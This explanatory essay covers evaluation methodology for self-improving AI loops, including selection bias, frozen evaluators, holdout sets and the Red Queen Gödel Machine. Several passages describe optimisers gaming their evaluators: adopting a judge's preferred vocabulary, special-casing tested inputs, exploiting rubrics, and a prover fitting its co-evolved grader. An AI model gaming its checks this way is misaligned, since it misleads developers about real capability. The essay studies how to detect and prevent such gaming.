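# Evaluator epochs, protected holdouts and paired comparison in the iterative optimisation of AI systems

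## Why a score becomes unreliable once a system is tuned against it

Developers increasingly improve AI systems through a loop in which a program or a person proposes a change, runs the changed system on a set of tasks, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. Language models can now write the proposals themselves, so a loop may run for days without anyone reading each version. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each run up to twenty rounds and 48 hours. It lists autonomous scientific research, automated post-training of models and the rewriting of agent software as current lines of work on self-improvement. Similar loops tune prompts. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying agent whose edits extend to the code that makes the improvements.

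In iterative optimisation, the score determines which changes are kept, and developers often also report it as a measure of progress. This is a problem because selecting versions by a score makes that score a biased measure of how much the selection improved the system.

Three safeguards limit the damage. An evaluator epoch is a period of a run during which the evaluator stays the same. The evaluator is everything that turns a system's behaviour into a score: tests, judge models, rubrics, scoring code, time limits and task versions. A protected holdout is a set of tasks that influence no decisions during the run and are scored only at the end. A paired comparison runs two versions of a system on the same tasks and analyses the difference task by task.

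### The loop

A coding assistant, for example, can use a language model to read a bug report from a software project and edit the project's code until the tests pass. The model's harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it, which developers can change without retraining the model. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one language model, the optimiser, rewrote the harness of another over six rounds, while the weights of both stayed frozen. The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a regularly refreshed pool of GitHub issues.

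In one round, the optimiser might read transcripts of the assistant's failed attempts, notice that the assistant often submits a patch without running the test suite, and add a tool for running the suite and an instruction to use it. The edited harness is a candidate. The assistant attempts a set of tasks under the candidate, and the evaluator marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. An acceptance rule then compares the candidate's success rate with that of the incumbent, the version currently kept. Under the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, the version with the higher score becomes the incumbent, however small the margin, and the next proposal starts from that version. The version that the run began with is called the seed.

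Some optimisation loops keep an archive of past patches and recombine them, because a single sequence of edits can get stuck when an early choice constrains later ones.

Later versions are not reliably better than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues also ran the optimiser from *Meta-Harness* (2026), an agent that inspects raw code, execution traces and earlier failures before proposing anything. The seed harness solved 34.0% of the test tasks, the harness from round four 39.2%, and the harness from the sixth and last round 35.8%. These results come from a single run, and the standard errors of about one percentage point reflect only variation between repeated evaluations on the same tasks. Someone has to choose among the versions, and the obvious way is by score.

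### Three sets of tasks

The tasks in a careful run fall into three groups, according to what the optimiser may see and what the scores decide.

The search set is open to the optimiser, which may read the tasks, the assistant's transcripts and the reasons for each failure, since it could hardly diagnose anything otherwise. Wang and colleagues used a search set of 110 tasks.

Validation scores determine which candidates survive, but the optimiser does not see the text of the validation tasks or the transcripts. In the coding-assistant runs, which had 50 validation tasks, it received only a short summary after each round: its validation accuracy so far, the identifiers of the tasks that its latest edit had fixed or broken, whether those changes held on a rerun, and how often its code had raised errors. The summary still gives the search information about the validation tasks, and the same scores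 are used to pick the final harness, so Wang and colleagues warn that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy.

The protected holdout influences nothing until the run is over. Here it consisted of 108 tasks from the March 2026 release of SWE-rebench, which came out after every release used for the other two sets.

Other projects restrict validation feedback more tightly. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models optimise harnesses, shows the optimiser only one aggregate validation score. Projects also label their task sets differently, which causes confusion. Wang and colleagues' "training" tasks and Ursekar and colleagues' "development" tasks are both search sets. The 160 "validation" tasks in *Evo-Bench* are also a search set, because the optimiser reads their transcripts and task-level results. The 448 evaluation tasks in *Evo-Bench*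 are the holdout.

### The best of twenty

Suppose the optimiser has written twenty harnesses and none is any better than the others. Each would solve 60% of all the tasks that the assistant might ever meet. The developer scores each one on 100 randomly drawn tasks. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. A score of 56 or 64 would surprise nobody.

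If the errors in the twenty scores are independent and roughly normal, the largest error lies on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tabulates the expected maximum divided by the square root of the summed variances. For twenty candidates this is 0.418, and multiplying by √20 gives 1.87. The top score should therefore be about 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 9 points too high, so the developer sees a harness at 69% that scores about 60% on fresh tasks. The chance that at least one of the twenty reaches 65% or more is about 98%.

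Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 5 points with four to about 8.7 with sixteen. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so using 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve the 9 points. A common approximation for the factor, √(2 ln K) for K candidates, gives 2.45 for twenty and would put the bias at 12 points. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this approximation holds only for large K.

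Accepting or rejecting a single candidate is already a selection, so the problem does not require twenty candidates. If a candidate is truly 4.9 points worse than the incumbent, and the measured difference has a standard error of 4.9 points, greedy acceptance lets it through about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that the measured gain in those cases is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors, or 7.5 points. The harmful edit therefore enters the harness and is logged as an average improvement of 2.6 points.

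### Why real candidates usually show less

The figure of 9 points assumes independent errors, but the errors of successive harnesses for one assistant are correlated. The harnesses share an underlying model and most of their code, and the developer normally scores them all on the same tasks. If the 100 tasks happen to be easy, all twenty scores go up together.

Each candidate's error can be split into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it does not affect which candidate wins, and it averages to zero over repeated draws of tasks. Only a candidate's own part can make it win by luck. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the candidate's own part has a standard deviation of 4.9 × √(1 − ρ) points. The expected overstatement drops from 9 points to about 6.5 at a correlation of 0.5, and to about 4 at 0.8.

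Real differences between candidates reduce the bias further, because then the winner wins partly on merit. Under a normal model, Hu and Tang derive an overstatement of

κ × e²/√(s² + e²),

where e is the standard deviation of a candidate's own error, s the standard deviation of the true effects, and κ the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.87 for twenty). With s = 0 the formula gives back the original case. If the true success rates vary as much as the errors do, a bias of 9 points becomes 6.5.

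Both effects appear in measurements by Viakhirev and colleagues. They scored one 7-billion-parameter model in eight configurations, with different prompting and sampling settings, on the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They repeated the draw of questions 20,000 times. The largest of the eight errors averaged 5.2 points. If the errors had been independent and normal, with the same variances, the largest would have averaged about 8.5 points, by a calculation from the variances behind their figures. The highest score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by only 3.1 points, because the configurations differed in true accuracy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues more generally that similar models overfit a shared test set less, even when an analyst picks each new model based on earlier results.

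Reporting the best candidate's score on the same data used to choose it inflates the result. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), this inflation grew from 1.5 points with three candidates to 4.0 with fifty. A difference that large can make one method look better than another just because it tried more versions. Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and checked the results on 600 separate items. With 16 selection items, reused in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They tested instructions on classification and arithmetic tasks, not harnesses for coding agents, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but scores would very likely still be inflated.

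### Four causes of a misleading gain

Selecting on noise, as with the twenty harnesses, requires no cleverness from the optimiser. Random edits would produce it.

Adapting to particular tasks requires information about them. For example, the optimiser may read that the assistant failed in a certain repository because it looked for the tests in the wrong folder, and then write the right folder into the prompt. The gain on that task is real and will probably recur on every rerun, but the change doesn't help in other repositories. *Meta-Harness* mentions that such overfitting in code can take the form of brittle chains of if-statements or hard-coded answer categories, and that a reader can spot these.

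It is still unclear how much of the reported progress in harness optimisation comes from overfitting. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for validation and 34 held out. Averaged over three models, the original and evolved harnesses both solved 63.2% of the held-out tasks. They interpret this as a strong tendency to overfit, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. When they searched and measured on the same 89 tasks, evolution raised single-attempt success only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose, and 34 tasks are too few to rule out a real improvement of a few points.

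An optimiser can also exploit a flaw in the evaluator. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a language model judged whether another model's explanations matched the expected reasoning. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects, which the tuning was meant to improve, did not change. This is a single case from Wahi's own work, but the same thing could easily happen elsewhere. For example, if a project's tests check only the inputs named in the bug report, a harness that leads the assistant to special-case those inputs will score well.

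A judge's errors do harm when they favour some behaviour the optimiser can produce over better behaviour. An error that adds five points to every score can't be exploited, because the judge still ranks candidates correctly, as Wahi notes of constant errors in general.

Finally, the evaluator may change while the system stays the same. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, fixing outdated software dependencies, unsuitable resource limits and instructions that did not match their tests. Suppose the repairs made five previously impossible tasks solvable for any harness. A developer who scored the incumbent on the old version and the candidate on the new one would see a gain of 5.6 points from the repairs alone.

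A score can also fall without the system getting worse. The method in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps its search set fixed while it searches for a better harness, then builds the next search set from tasks that the assistant never solved in the latest round of model training. This is a sensible way to find new failures, but it means a lower score in the next round is no evidence of a worse assistant. Some systems, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, replace the evaluator on purpose.

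### Which safeguard addresses which cause

| Cause | Evaluator epoch | Protected holdout | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting on noise | No help | Removes the selection bias from the final score | Reduces the noise, but a winner's score stays biased |
| Adapting to the particular tasks | No help | Exposes it, if the holdout tasks are truly new | No help on tasks the optimiser has read |
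| Exploiting a flaw in the evaluator | Does not remove it | Does not remove it if the same evaluator scores the holdout | Does not remove it |
| A change in the evaluator | Prevents it within the epoch | No help unless the baseline gets a new score too | Prevents it if both versions run under the same evaluator |

None of evaluator epochs, protected holdouts or paired comparison removes a flaw in the evaluator that the optimiser has exploited. Holding the evaluator fixed for an epoch gives the optimiser more time to find such a flaw. Fresh holdout tasks will not help if the same judge scores them with the same bias towards certain words, and a paired comparison will show that the judge favours the candidate more often than the incumbent. Detecting the problem takes evidence from outside the evaluator, such as independently written tests or expert review.

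A holdout can measure the damage but cannot prevent it. By the time anyone scores the holdout, the loop may have used its whole budget on edits that fit the search tasks. The result also does not identify the cause. In most of the runs by Ursekar and colleagues, the submitted harness's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. Overfitting through selection would produce that pattern, and so would a test set that happened to be harder than the validation set. They could not tell which explanation was correct, and claimed only that the best validation score was too optimistic.

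## Holding the evaluator fixed, and how to replace it

Comparing a candidate with the incumbent requires the same evaluator for both. Keeping the evaluator the same is hard because it has many parts, some of which belong to other companies and change without notice. Developers also eventually find a fault in one of the parts and want to fix it in the middle of a run.

### What to freeze and record

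Some parts of an evaluator are easy to overlook, such as the software environment the tests run in, the sampling settings of a judge model, and the rule for scoring a run that crashes.

| Part | What to record | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Exact version, the endpoint that served it, the date | The provider updates the model behind the same name |
| Judge prompt and rubric | Full text | Someone clarifies a criterion halfway through |
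| Judge settings | Temperature, token limit, stop sequences, treatment of unreadable verdicts | A shorter token limit cuts off some verdicts |
| Tests and scoring code | Exact revision of the code | A bug fix alters what counts as a pass |
| Tasks and environment | Task versions, container images, versions of outside packages | A package publishes a new release |
| Limits | Time, steps, processors, memory | Busier machines do less work in the same time |

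Most of the entries on judges follow *EPC* (2026), an anonymous paper under review. It describes a protocol for measuring how strongly a judge's preferences shape an agent that learns from its verdicts. The protocol's reference prompt includes only the first 300 characters of each response. A developer could easily overlook a cut-off like this, and changing it would create a different evaluator.

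Hosted judges are the hardest part to freeze. *EPC* warns that companies update them without notice and that measurements can go out of date within weeks. The risk is real, but the paper's evidence for it is weak. Its GPT-4o measurements went through third-party gateways, which may affect the results, and the two values it cites as a reversal within four weeks come from different models.

A developer can check for drift by saving about fifty outputs with their verdicts from the start of the epoch and having the judge rescore them daily. Some verdicts may flip even when nothing has changed, so the developer should measure the normal rate of disagreement on the first day. A clear jump above that rate means the epoch has ended, even if nobody planned it. Running a judge with downloadable weights on the developer's own machines avoids this drift.

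### How far a revision can move the scores

Changing the evaluator can change an agent's score. *Benchmarks as Software* reports scores for 19 agents before and after the repair of 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench, and some scores rose by as much as 12 percentage points. In one repaired task, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), the tests expected a Spark SQL query while the instructions asked for PostgreSQL, so an agent could fail by following the instructions. Eight other tasks had too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably.

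Sources differ on how many tasks the revision changed. The dataset page at Harbor, which distributes the benchmark, reports 26 modified tasks. The discrepancy is a good reason to record the exact revision of the files as well as the version number.

The ranking of the 19 agents barely changed between the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.958. That is reassuring for a leaderboard of very different agents, but less so for an optimisation loop. By the usual formula, this correlation still allows a typical shift of one or two places. Successive harnesses in a loop often differ by only a point or two, so a small reshuffle can reverse an acceptance decision.

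Time limits can matter even more than faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* also ran the same OpenAI model in two harnesses, and switching from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered the score by up to 29.9 points. A longer time limit per task closed the gap, so Terminus 2 was slower rather than less capable. A loop that rewrites harnesses will favour edits that save time under a tight limit and edits that add checks under a generous one. Changing the limit halfway can therefore change the harnesses' ranking as well as their scores.

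Scores on composite indices also change when the index is revised. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares language models, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 on its Intelligence Index and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Version 4.3 of the index, from September, lists the same two models at 50 and 47, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra at 53. Comparing Astra's 53 with Fable 5's old 60 would make Astra look seven points worse, but on version 4.3 it is three points better.

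Version 4.3 introduced a new edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced another agent benchmark with 657 business workflows. According to a copy of the announcement kept by The Code, a newsletter, the company also switched the Terminal-Bench harness from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent, and the new edition has different time limits. Version 4.2 had come out three days earlier. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell from the totals which changes lowered the scores.

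Subtracting a constant would not fix the comparison either, because Fable 5's score fell by 10 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 12. Subtracting 10 points from Sol's old score would leave it two points too high.

### Bridge runs

A developer who changes an evaluator needs some versions of the system with scores on both sides of the change. A bridge run provides them by scoring the seed and the incumbent under the old evaluator and the new one. Suppose that the coding assistant's evaluator has just had some faulty tasks repaired, with these results:

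| Version | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 40% | 49% |
| Incumbent | 52% | 58% |
| Next candidate | not scored | 60% |

Under the new evaluator, the next candidate beats the incumbent by 2 points, and the total gain since the start of the run is 11 points. Comparing the candidate's new score with the incumbent's old score would wrongly give a lead of 8 points. Adding the 12 points gained in the first epoch to the 2 gained in the second gives 14, which is not the total gain under either evaluator.

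Scoring the seed as well as the incumbent takes more runs, but it shows how the change affected the incumbent's gain over the seed. Here that gain shrank from 12 points to 9. The incumbent may have been exploiting flaws that the repair removed, or its old score may have been lucky, since the loop selected it for scoring well. The repair may also have made several tasks easy enough for both versions to pass.

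The repair in Terminal-Bench 2.1 left at least 61 tasks unchanged, and those tasks can help to separate these explanations. If the incumbent's lead also shrinks on them when both versions attempt them again, the repair cannot be the reason. But a shift of 3 points on a few dozen tasks could easily be chance.

If only the judge has changed, rescoring stored outputs is enough to compare the old and new evaluators, and it avoids variation between the assistant's separate attempts. New tasks or time limits require fresh attempts. In both cases, the old evaluator must still be available. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) page says the company has moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and no longer runs the older version on new models. Anyone who needs to compare those models' scores across the two versions will have to run the old one themselves.

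The developer should choose the new evaluator before looking at the bridge scores. *DecoEvo*, which describes a method for evolving rubrics, points out that choosing a rubric by the current system's score can make the system appear to improve just because the new rubric is easier to satisfy.

### A system that replaces its own evaluator

Some tasks have no test suite to freeze. No script can measure whether a scientific paper is good, so the evaluator has to be a model, and one that separates good drafts from bad at the start of a run may be of little use once every draft satisfies it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) presents a system that improves its evaluators during the run and replaces them at set points. The system is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that a species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

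The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which searches a tree of agents that edit their own code. Each node is a workspace containing task agents, such as a paper writer, evaluators, such as a paper reviewer, and a meta-agent that can edit all the code in the workspace, including its own. The code that runs the search and records the scores is outside the workspace, so the meta-agent cannot change it.

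At the start, the system freezes one evaluator for each role that needs one. The search then alternates between two kinds of step. In one, it picks a workspace, favouring those whose descendants have done well, and the meta-agent edits a copy. In the other, it runs an agent on a single task and records a success or a failure. Each record lists the evaluators that influenced it. A coder's test results depend on no learned evaluator, while a reviewer's verdict on the coder's patch depends on that reviewer.

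Every new workspace contains its own version of the reviewer, so the search also produces challengers to the current one. The system scores them on an anchor set, which is a set of examples with trusted labels. The anchor set was 100 papers for paper reviewing, half accepted and half rejected, and 100 human-graded proofs for proof grading.

### Choosing the winner at a checkpoint

At set points in the run, called checkpoints, the system compares the frozen evaluator with its challengers. It does not simply compare their accuracies, because a challenger may have judged only a handful of anchor items. If an evaluator has given S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, the system represents its accuracy by the distribution

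Beta(1 + S, 1 + F).

The probability distribution for an evaluator's accuracy starts with all accuracies equally likely and is then updated on the verdicts. The evaluator's score is the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that its accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. The evaluator with the highest score is selected, and the frozen evaluator stays in use if there is a tie.

An evaluator with 70 correct verdicts out of 100 has a 5% quantile of about 0.62. One with 8 out of 10 has higher raw accuracy, but its 5% quantile is only about 0.53, so the first ranks higher.

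The rule gives only partial protection against small samples and none against small differences. A challenger with 71 correct out of 100 replaces an incumbent with 70 out of 100, although Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues write in a plain-language account of the work that a challenger wins only when they are fairly sure it is better. A challenger can also win by luck on a small sample. The system considers an evaluator after five anchor verdicts, and six correct out of six gives a quantile of about 0.65, enough to beat 70 out of 100. An evaluator that is right only 60% of the time gets six out of six in about 5% of cases. If twenty such challengers had each judged six items, the chance that at least one had a perfect record would be about 62%.

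Iacob and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse a replacement can be. Let Q(e) be the exact score of evaluator e on the whole anchor set, and suppose that every candidate's estimate is within η of it. Then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The factor of 2 arises because the two errors can point in opposite directions. With η at 5 points, an incumbent with an exact score of 80 might be estimated at 75, and a challenger with an exact score just above 70 might be estimated at just above 75. The challenger would then replace the incumbent despite being almost 10 points worse. Since the estimate is the cautious 5% quantile, η also has to cover the gap between that quantile and the observed accuracy, which is already 8 points for 70 correct out of 100.

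If the system scored every candidate on the whole anchor set and compared the exact results, η would be zero and every replacement would be more accurate on the anchor set, though not necessarily on other papers. An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 anchor papers has a standard error of 4 percentage points as an estimate of accuracy on papers in general.

### Erasing the old scores

When a challenger wins, the system deletes every record that depended on the old evaluator and recalculates the standing of every workspace. It keeps the papers, the patches and the records that did not involve the old evaluator.

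For example, suppose a coder has 40 test results, 28 of them passes, and 40 verdicts from the old reviewer, 36 of them favourable. Its pooled success rate is 64 out of 80, or 80%. Replacing the reviewer erases the old verdicts, which leaves only the test results and a rate of 70%. If the new reviewer then accepts 20 of the same 40 patches, the rate becomes 48 out of 80, or 60%. Without erasure, the 36 favourable verdicts would keep raising the coder's rank even though the new reviewer rejected many of the same patches.

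Rescoring costs money. The system limits the cost by waiting until the search returns to an old workspace and then applying the new evaluator to the stored output. It also spaces the checkpoints exponentially, after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. A checkpoint after c evaluations can make at most c records obsolete. For one evaluator role, a budget of B evaluations and a ratio ρ between successive checkpoints, the total number of records to rescore is therefore at most

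ρB/(ρ − 1),

which is 2B when the ratio is 2. The main runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations. The last checkpoint in such a run comes at 8,192, and rescoring everything at every checkpoint would take 16,383 evaluations, well within the limit of 24,576. Rescoring everything after each evaluation would take about 75 million.

A higher ratio would use fewer resources but give better evaluators fewer chances to replace the current one. With a ratio of 2, the evaluator chosen at the last checkpoint guides the final third of such a run.

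### What the experiments found

The main comparison is between the Red Queen search and the same kind of search with fixed evaluators. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks, the best coder from the Red Queen search solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best coder from the fixed-evaluator search solved 21 (75.0%). Each percentage has a standard error of 7 or 8 points, and each search was run once. When the models had a high reasoning budget, the gap shrank to one task.

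It is also doubtful that better judging produced even those two tasks. The Red Queen search added a code reviewer, whose verdicts on every patch helped steer the search. The search had replaced this reviewer three times by the time it generated its best coder. Every reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed their tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such a reviewer provides almost no signal. The last reviewer, which took over after the best coder was generated, accepted 21% of the failing patches but only 35% of the passing ones. The coder may instead have benefited from edits to code that it shared with the reviewer.

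On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9% on 166 held-out tasks, a difference of three tasks. The Red Queen search used fewer tokens.

Paper writing showed a much larger difference. Four automated reviewers each judged 100 papers per writer. On average, they accepted 21.8% of the papers from the fixed-evaluator search and 38.8% of those from the Red Queen search at a similar cost. The best writer from the full Red Queen run reached 40.5%. One of the reviewers came from that run, but excluding it changes the gap between the fixed-evaluator writer and the best Red Queen writer little, with averages of 25.7% and 43.7%.

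However, the absolute acceptance rates mean very little, because the strictest reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and the most lenient accepted 86%. The writer learned to get more papers accepted by automated reviewers, including some that did not steer its search. No human expert judged any of the papers, so the result doesn't show whether they are better science.

The results for proof writing were mixed. On 20 Olympiad problems, the best co-evolved prover had the highest average score, 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-built system and 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search. The standard errors were about 0.4. The hand-built system produced more proofs that earned full credit. Part of the co-evolved prover's advantage also came from the grader that had evolved alongside it, as the number of proofs receiving full credit from each grader shows:

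| Prover | ProofAutoGrader, a fixed grader | Grader from the fixed-evaluator search | Co-evolved grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Best co-evolved prover | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The three graders gave the same totals for the first two provers and disagreed only about the one that had evolved with the third grader. Without that grader, the co-evolved prover averaged 4.03, slightly below the hand-built system's 4.08. This is consistent with the prover having adapted to what its own grader rewards. Twenty problems are too few to be sure, and the co-evolved grader may instead be better at recognising terse proofs, which it was instructed to credit in one of its later edits.

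The controls give clearer evidence that a fixed evaluator can stop being useful. By the end of a paper-writing run with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer was accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish a better draft from a worse one.

Another control replaced reviewers but kept the old scores. The ranking of workspaces then hardly changed after a replacement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90, whereas erasing the scores led to lasting changes. This confirms that erasure lets a new evaluator influence the search. It does not show that the search ends with something better, because the final reviewers scored 95.0% on the anchor with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of about 10 points.

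Changing the tasks between epochs may help too. Iacob and colleagues also had agents write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and tested whether the same agents could write rewards for jumping. Five searches kept the original walking task throughout, while another five added obstacles after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50. All five searches with obstacles led to a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without. The sample is small, but this experiment repeated the whole search, unlike the coding, paper and proof comparisons.

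### What the anchor set can teach

The anchor set is what stops the evaluators from drifting towards whatever the agents happen to produce. It has two weaknesses.

The system uses the same anchor set at every checkpoint. In the DeepSWE run, it replaced the code reviewer 11 times, always with the candidate that had the highest anchor score. The winner's score is therefore likely to be too high, as is the score of the best harness out of twenty. How quickly a labelled set becomes unreliable through this repeated selection depends on its size and on how often the search uses it. Measuring the final evaluator's accuracy requires labelled examples that were not used to select it. Iacob and colleagues set such examples aside for their reviewers and graders.

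An evaluator also learns only the distinctions its labels reflect. On DeepSWE the labels recorded whether a patch had passed its tests, so the ideal reviewer would predict test results without running the tests, and would accept code that passed but was hard to maintain. In their plain-language account, Iacob and colleagues suggest that the reviewer on Polyglot caught maintainability problems that tests miss. The labels there came from accepted and rejected pull requests, which could reflect such concerns. But one of the promoted reviewers in that run had evolved instructions not to fail a patch over style unless there was a concrete risk to correctness.

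Adding another objective can correct biases that the labels don't detect. The paper reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, a bias that a set of human-written papers cannot reveal. The Red Queen system collected the machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The new score gave half its weight to accepted anchor papers, a quarter to rejected anchor papers and a quarter to the collected machine-written papers.

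The selected reviewer accepted about 30% of papers from each source. That is not enough to call it calibrated, as Iacob and colleagues do, because nobody had checked that the machine-written papers deserved rejection, and the reviewer accepted only 32% of the human papers when half had been accepted in reality. Its accuracy on held-out papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. Adding human verdicts on the system's own papers to the anchor set would be a better remedy, though a more expensive one.

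### Keeping one evaluator for the whole run

Many developers will be better off keeping the evaluator fixed. Using a single evaluator keeps every score in the run comparable without a bridge or erasure, and saves the labelled data that choosing a replacement would use up. It also makes the result easy to explain.

Liu, Li and Srikanth (2026) propose such a protocol in *EPOCH*, whose name is unrelated to evaluator epochs. The developer first establishes a working baseline and a standard command for evaluating it. Every later round uses that command, and the component that judges a change is separate from the ones that propose and implement it. Liu and colleagues argue that this prevents drift from improvised scripts and changing procedures. Their support for this is more reasoning than experimental evidence, because they tried the protocol only on small problems, such as speeding up a program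 that calculates Fibonacci numbers, and did not compare it with a run that changed its evaluator.

Even this protocol allows one kind of planned change. When code is being improved, the objective is correctness until all the tests pass, and then speed. Declaring the switch in advance removes the temptation to redefine success after seeing the scores, but the speed measurements still belong to a new epoch.

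A fixed evaluator is the sensible choice when trustworthy tests exist, the system still fails many of them, and the run is short. A developer might change the evaluator during a run because nearly every candidate passes, a task turns out to be broken, or the system has found a way to score well without doing the work. In the last two cases, the developer can instead stop the run, repair the evaluator and start again from the seed. This takes more computing time but ensures that no part of the final system was selected using the faulty evaluator.

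### Building a metric from ten examples

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address a harder case, in which no reliable evaluator exists and only ten reference examples are available. Their method builds a metric from small detectors, each of which detects a particular drawback in an output. The search adds, revises and retires detectors so that the metric agrees with the ten examples, and it uses consensus across unlabelled outputs to limit overfitting to them. The metric and the agent's skills improve together, as in the Red Queen system, but people can read the detectors and see what each one penalises. A second set of reference examples, withheld from the metric, serves as an audit.

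Zhang and colleagues compared this with improving the same skills using the true answers or, where none existed, the best available rubric. Across code generation, database queries and report writing, the evolved metric achieved between 88% and 110% of the gain that the true answers or rubric produced on held-out tasks. The report-writing result is weaker because it only matches a rubric, which may itself be wrong.

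Ten examples are very few to judge a metric by. Under the Red Queen system's rule, even a metric that got eight of the ten right would have a 5% quantile of only 0.53, barely above chance for yes-or-no verdicts. The results suggest that the safeguards around the examples did much to keep the metric useful. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied the metric to its reference examples, it collapsed into a detector that no longer measured anything useful.

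Despite the safeguards, the evolved skills in the report-writing task came to exploit the rubric, and only an independent judge detected this. Adding a single detector fixed the flaw. A task-aware judge then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it expressed a preference.

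## Dividing the tasks and hiding the holdout from the optimiser

Even with a fixed evaluator, a gain may not extend beyond the tasks used in the search. To test this with a protected holdout, the developer must choose the holdout tasks before the optimiser writes its first candidate and keep information about them from the optimiser.

### Making the split

Suppose the coding assistant's developer has 200 bug reports from 25 repositories, and the seed harness solves 120 of them. The developer wants a holdout of about 40 tasks and will use the rest for search and validation. The procedure has five steps:

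1. Put related tasks into groups. Tasks from the same repository, template or source document belong together.
2. Run the seed once on every task and record which ones it solves. Record an estimate of difficulty too, such as the size of the original fix.
3. Assign whole groups to the three sets, so that each set has a similar mix of difficulty and a similar share of tasks that the seed solves.
4. Save the list of assignments and leave it alone for the rest of the run.
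5. Move the holdout tasks, their answers and the seed's transcripts on them to storage that the optimiser's process cannot read.

Balancing the sets this way is called stratification. The seed's results matter because a new harness can gain only on tasks that the seed fails. A holdout of 40 should contain 16 such tasks. If the developer drew 40 tasks at random, the seed's success rate on them would have a standard deviation of about 7 points around 60%, so a holdout with only 12 or 13 failures would not be unusual. A harness that fixes a quarter of the seed's failures gains 10 points on a holdout with 16 failures and 7.5 points on one with 12.

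Keeping all tasks from a repository in the same set makes an exact balance impossible. A program can try a thousand random assignments and keep the most balanced one, which is harmless if done before any candidate exists. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a method for improving agents that operate a desktop computer, divides 361 tasks into 80 for search, 80 for validation and 201 for the final test, with the same proportion of each domain in each set. The required size of the holdout depends on the smallest gain the developer wants to detect.

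Some projects use a task's content to decide which side of the split it goes on. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) does this for programs that each appear in two forms, one for writing code and one for repairing annotations. Both forms of a program always go on the same side, and rerunning the procedure reproduces the split. A common method is to compute a hash, a number derived from the program's text, and put the program in the holdout if the number falls in the lowest fifth of the range. However, correcting a typo in the program would change the hash and could change its assignment, so the developer should still save the list of assignments.

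### Splitting at random, by family or by date

A random split inflates the result when related tasks fall on both sides and a system can use what it learns from one to solve another. *JavaVulBench* (2026) tests models that look for security flaws in Java code. With a random split, UniXcoder reached an F1 score of 0.446, where 1 would mean that it found every flaw without a false alarm. When each project was kept to one side of the split, its score fell to 0.298, and GraphCodeBERT's fell from 0.343 to 0.256.

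*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) reports a similar effect, and its cause, in models that predict which lines of code developers will delete first. The models are scored by concordance, the share of pairs they put in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was 0.83 when the data was split by file, about 0.75 when it was split by commit or directory, and 0.72 when the model had to predict a later period. Lines added in the same commit tend to survive or be deleted together, and splitting by file puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data.

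Both examples involve models trained directly on one side of the split. A harness optimiser passes on much less information about the tasks, because everything it learns has to fit into prompts and code, so a harness search may inflate scores less.

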